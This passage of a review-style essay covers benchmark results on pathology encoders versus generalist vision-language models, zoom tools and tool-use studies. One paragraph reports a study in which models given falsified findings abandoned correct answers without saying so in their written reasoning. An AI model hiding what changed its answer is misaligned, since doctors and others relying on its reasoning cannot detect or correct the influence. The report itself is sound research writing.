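Training on images from one field can also teach a model to rely on features that merely accompany the right answer. In September 2026, Zhang, Li and Zhang tested this in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* with a benchmark called MOSAIC. A model receives a reference image patch and must decide which of two others resembles it more. The correct one shows the same type of tissue from a different slide or hospital, and the other shows a different type from the same slide or hospital.

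The table gives the range of scores for five pathology encoders and six generalist VLMs, among them Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano.

| Dataset | The right patch comes from | Pathology encoders | Generalist VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2ST (breast) | Another slide | 44–46% | 53–57% |
| CCTGS (bowel) | Another slide | 55–72% | 64–75% |
| TIGER (breast) | Another slide | 19–23% | 35–46% |
| CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes) | Another hospital | 40–64% | 56–73% |
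| TCGA (lung) | Another hospital | 18–44% | 47–59% |
| BEETLE (breast) | Another hospital | 45–57% | 50–58% |

On TIGER, the encoders preferred the wrong patch about four times out of five. Encoders that couldn't tell tissues apart would score near 50%, so these must have relied on a misleading cue. Patches from the same slide share a stain, thickness and scanner. This cue couldn't distinguish the patches when all three came from one slide, and the best pathology encoder, Virchow2, then scored 73.5% on HER2ST. It scored 46% when the right patch came from another slide.

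More training data did not fix the problem. Encoders trained on over 100 million patches did no better than those trained on far fewer, so Zhang, Li and Zhang suspect the training method. Many such encoders learn by matching different views of the same patch, and the stain is a reliable clue to which views match.

The generalists did better overall, but all 17 models in the study, including six general image encoders, scored below 50% on TIGER, so the generalists also tended to follow the slide's appearance there. On BEETLE, the best models from the two groups scored one point apart.

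The comparison also favours the generalists. The researchers prompted them to look at cells and tissue structure and ignore staining, but compared the encoders' features by plain distance, which weights every feature equally. With a prompt that did not mention staining, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70.5% to 66.8% on CAMELYON16, still slightly above the best pathology encoder's 64.0%.

Plain distance seems to matter more than the prompt. The encoder inside the VLM Qwen3.5 scored 41% on TCGA using plain distance, but the whole VLM scored 59%, so the language model evidently made better use of the same encoder. Pathology encoders may likewise contain the right information, and a classifier trained on slides from many hospitals could learn to ignore the stain.

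### What a closer look adds

A zoom tool leaves the model unchanged but alters its input in several ways at once. It removes the object's surroundings, spreads the object over more visual tokens and may reveal pixels that an earlier resizing had discarded. An improvement after zooming therefore doesn't by itself show that lost detail caused the original error.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects. They collected 2,753 questions about everyday images and printed text that three VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters got wrong at first but right after a zoom. They then looked for the smallest change that would fix each error. As a control, they applied the same changes to a random region of the image.

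In the harshest setting, the models first saw images with one-seventeenth of the original pixels. Enlarging the relevant region of these blurry images fixed 47–73% of the errors, depending on the kind of image, while enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. As with the striped shoe, these images already contained enough detail, but it covered too few visual tokens. Fixing 23–50% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, required the original pixels, most often for text. When the first view had a quarter of the original pixels, that share fell to 12–23%.

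The best enlargement depended on the content. Objects became easier to read when enlarged up to 6 to 12 times their original size per side, while text became easier to read only up to about 4 times and harder beyond that. None of the images showed molecules or tissue, but small atom labels in a crowded reaction figure probably behave more like text.

Ge and colleagues told the models where to look. When the models had to find the region themselves in the harshest setting, the boxes they drew covered the target for only 19–62% of the questions, and 33–78% of the errors that a correct zoom would have fixed remained. Zooming therefore works well for a small detail that is easy to find, such as a bird's tail, but much less well for a metastasis that could be anywhere on a slide.

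### Tools that help and tools that confirm

A model that zooms in on an image and then answers correctly might have done so without zooming. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote a program to find out what a glove was made of. The program only displayed the original image again, and a model without tools answered correctly straight away.

One study examined two VLMs trained to use code on images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems they solved with tools, 93% for DeepEyesV2 and 96% for Thyme could also be solved by the same model without tools or by a similar model trained without them. This count somewhat favors the tool-free side, because a problem counts if either alternative solves it. But comparing each model directly with and without tools also shows little net benefit. When DeepEyesV2 used a tool, it corrected an error it would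 otherwise have made in 9.3% of cases and introduced a new one in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) similarly concludes that current training teaches models to use a zoom tool without harming their performance, but not to master it.

Both studies used small models and mostly everyday images or charts. Stronger models gain more from code when it does something they do badly themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a program to apply its judgement of tumour tissue to every part of a slide, and the models in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* used code to turn drawings into atomic coordinates. In such cases the program adds coverage or precise calculation but still depends on the model's reading of the image, so if the model misreads a wedge, the program will build the wrong molecule.

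A specialist tool can add knowledge that the model lacks, provided the model's query is open-ended. With access to CONCH, GPT-5 identified organs more accurately but cancer types less accurately. CONCH only ranked the diagnoses that GPT-5 had proposed. A tool that picks the most likely diagnosis from a complete list would be harder to misuse in this way.

False information from a tool can also change a model's answer from right to wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which a model would have answered correctly before it received false information from a tool. In 43 of them (13.9%), its answer became wrong. An AI model judged which tool outputs were false, so the exact rate is uncertain.

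*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, tested the same weakness on medical scans. Models first committed to an answer, then received a finding that was the opposite of the truth. Models that were more accurate on their own abandoned correct answers less often. Those that did change their answers did not mention it in their written reasoning, so a doctor reading that reasoning might not notice that the model had changed its answer because of the tool.

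A model can also continue a search that is failing. *Meissa* (2026) describes a medical model that answered a question about a pathology image by zooming in seven consecutive times. In a related case, the model kept cropping the same relative area until a 439 × 434 pixel image had shrunk to an unreadable 68 × 24 strip. In another attempt, the model recovered from a failed crop by returning to the original image and using a different tool to search it for a pinworm.

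Training can encourage this kind of recovery. *ZoomLynx* (2026) started several versions of a model from the same misplaced crop. The untrained version tended to keep inspecting irrelevant regions or to answer without enough evidence. The training data included the model's failed crops, along with steps added by a teacher model to correct them. After training, the model found the right region more often and gave better final answers.
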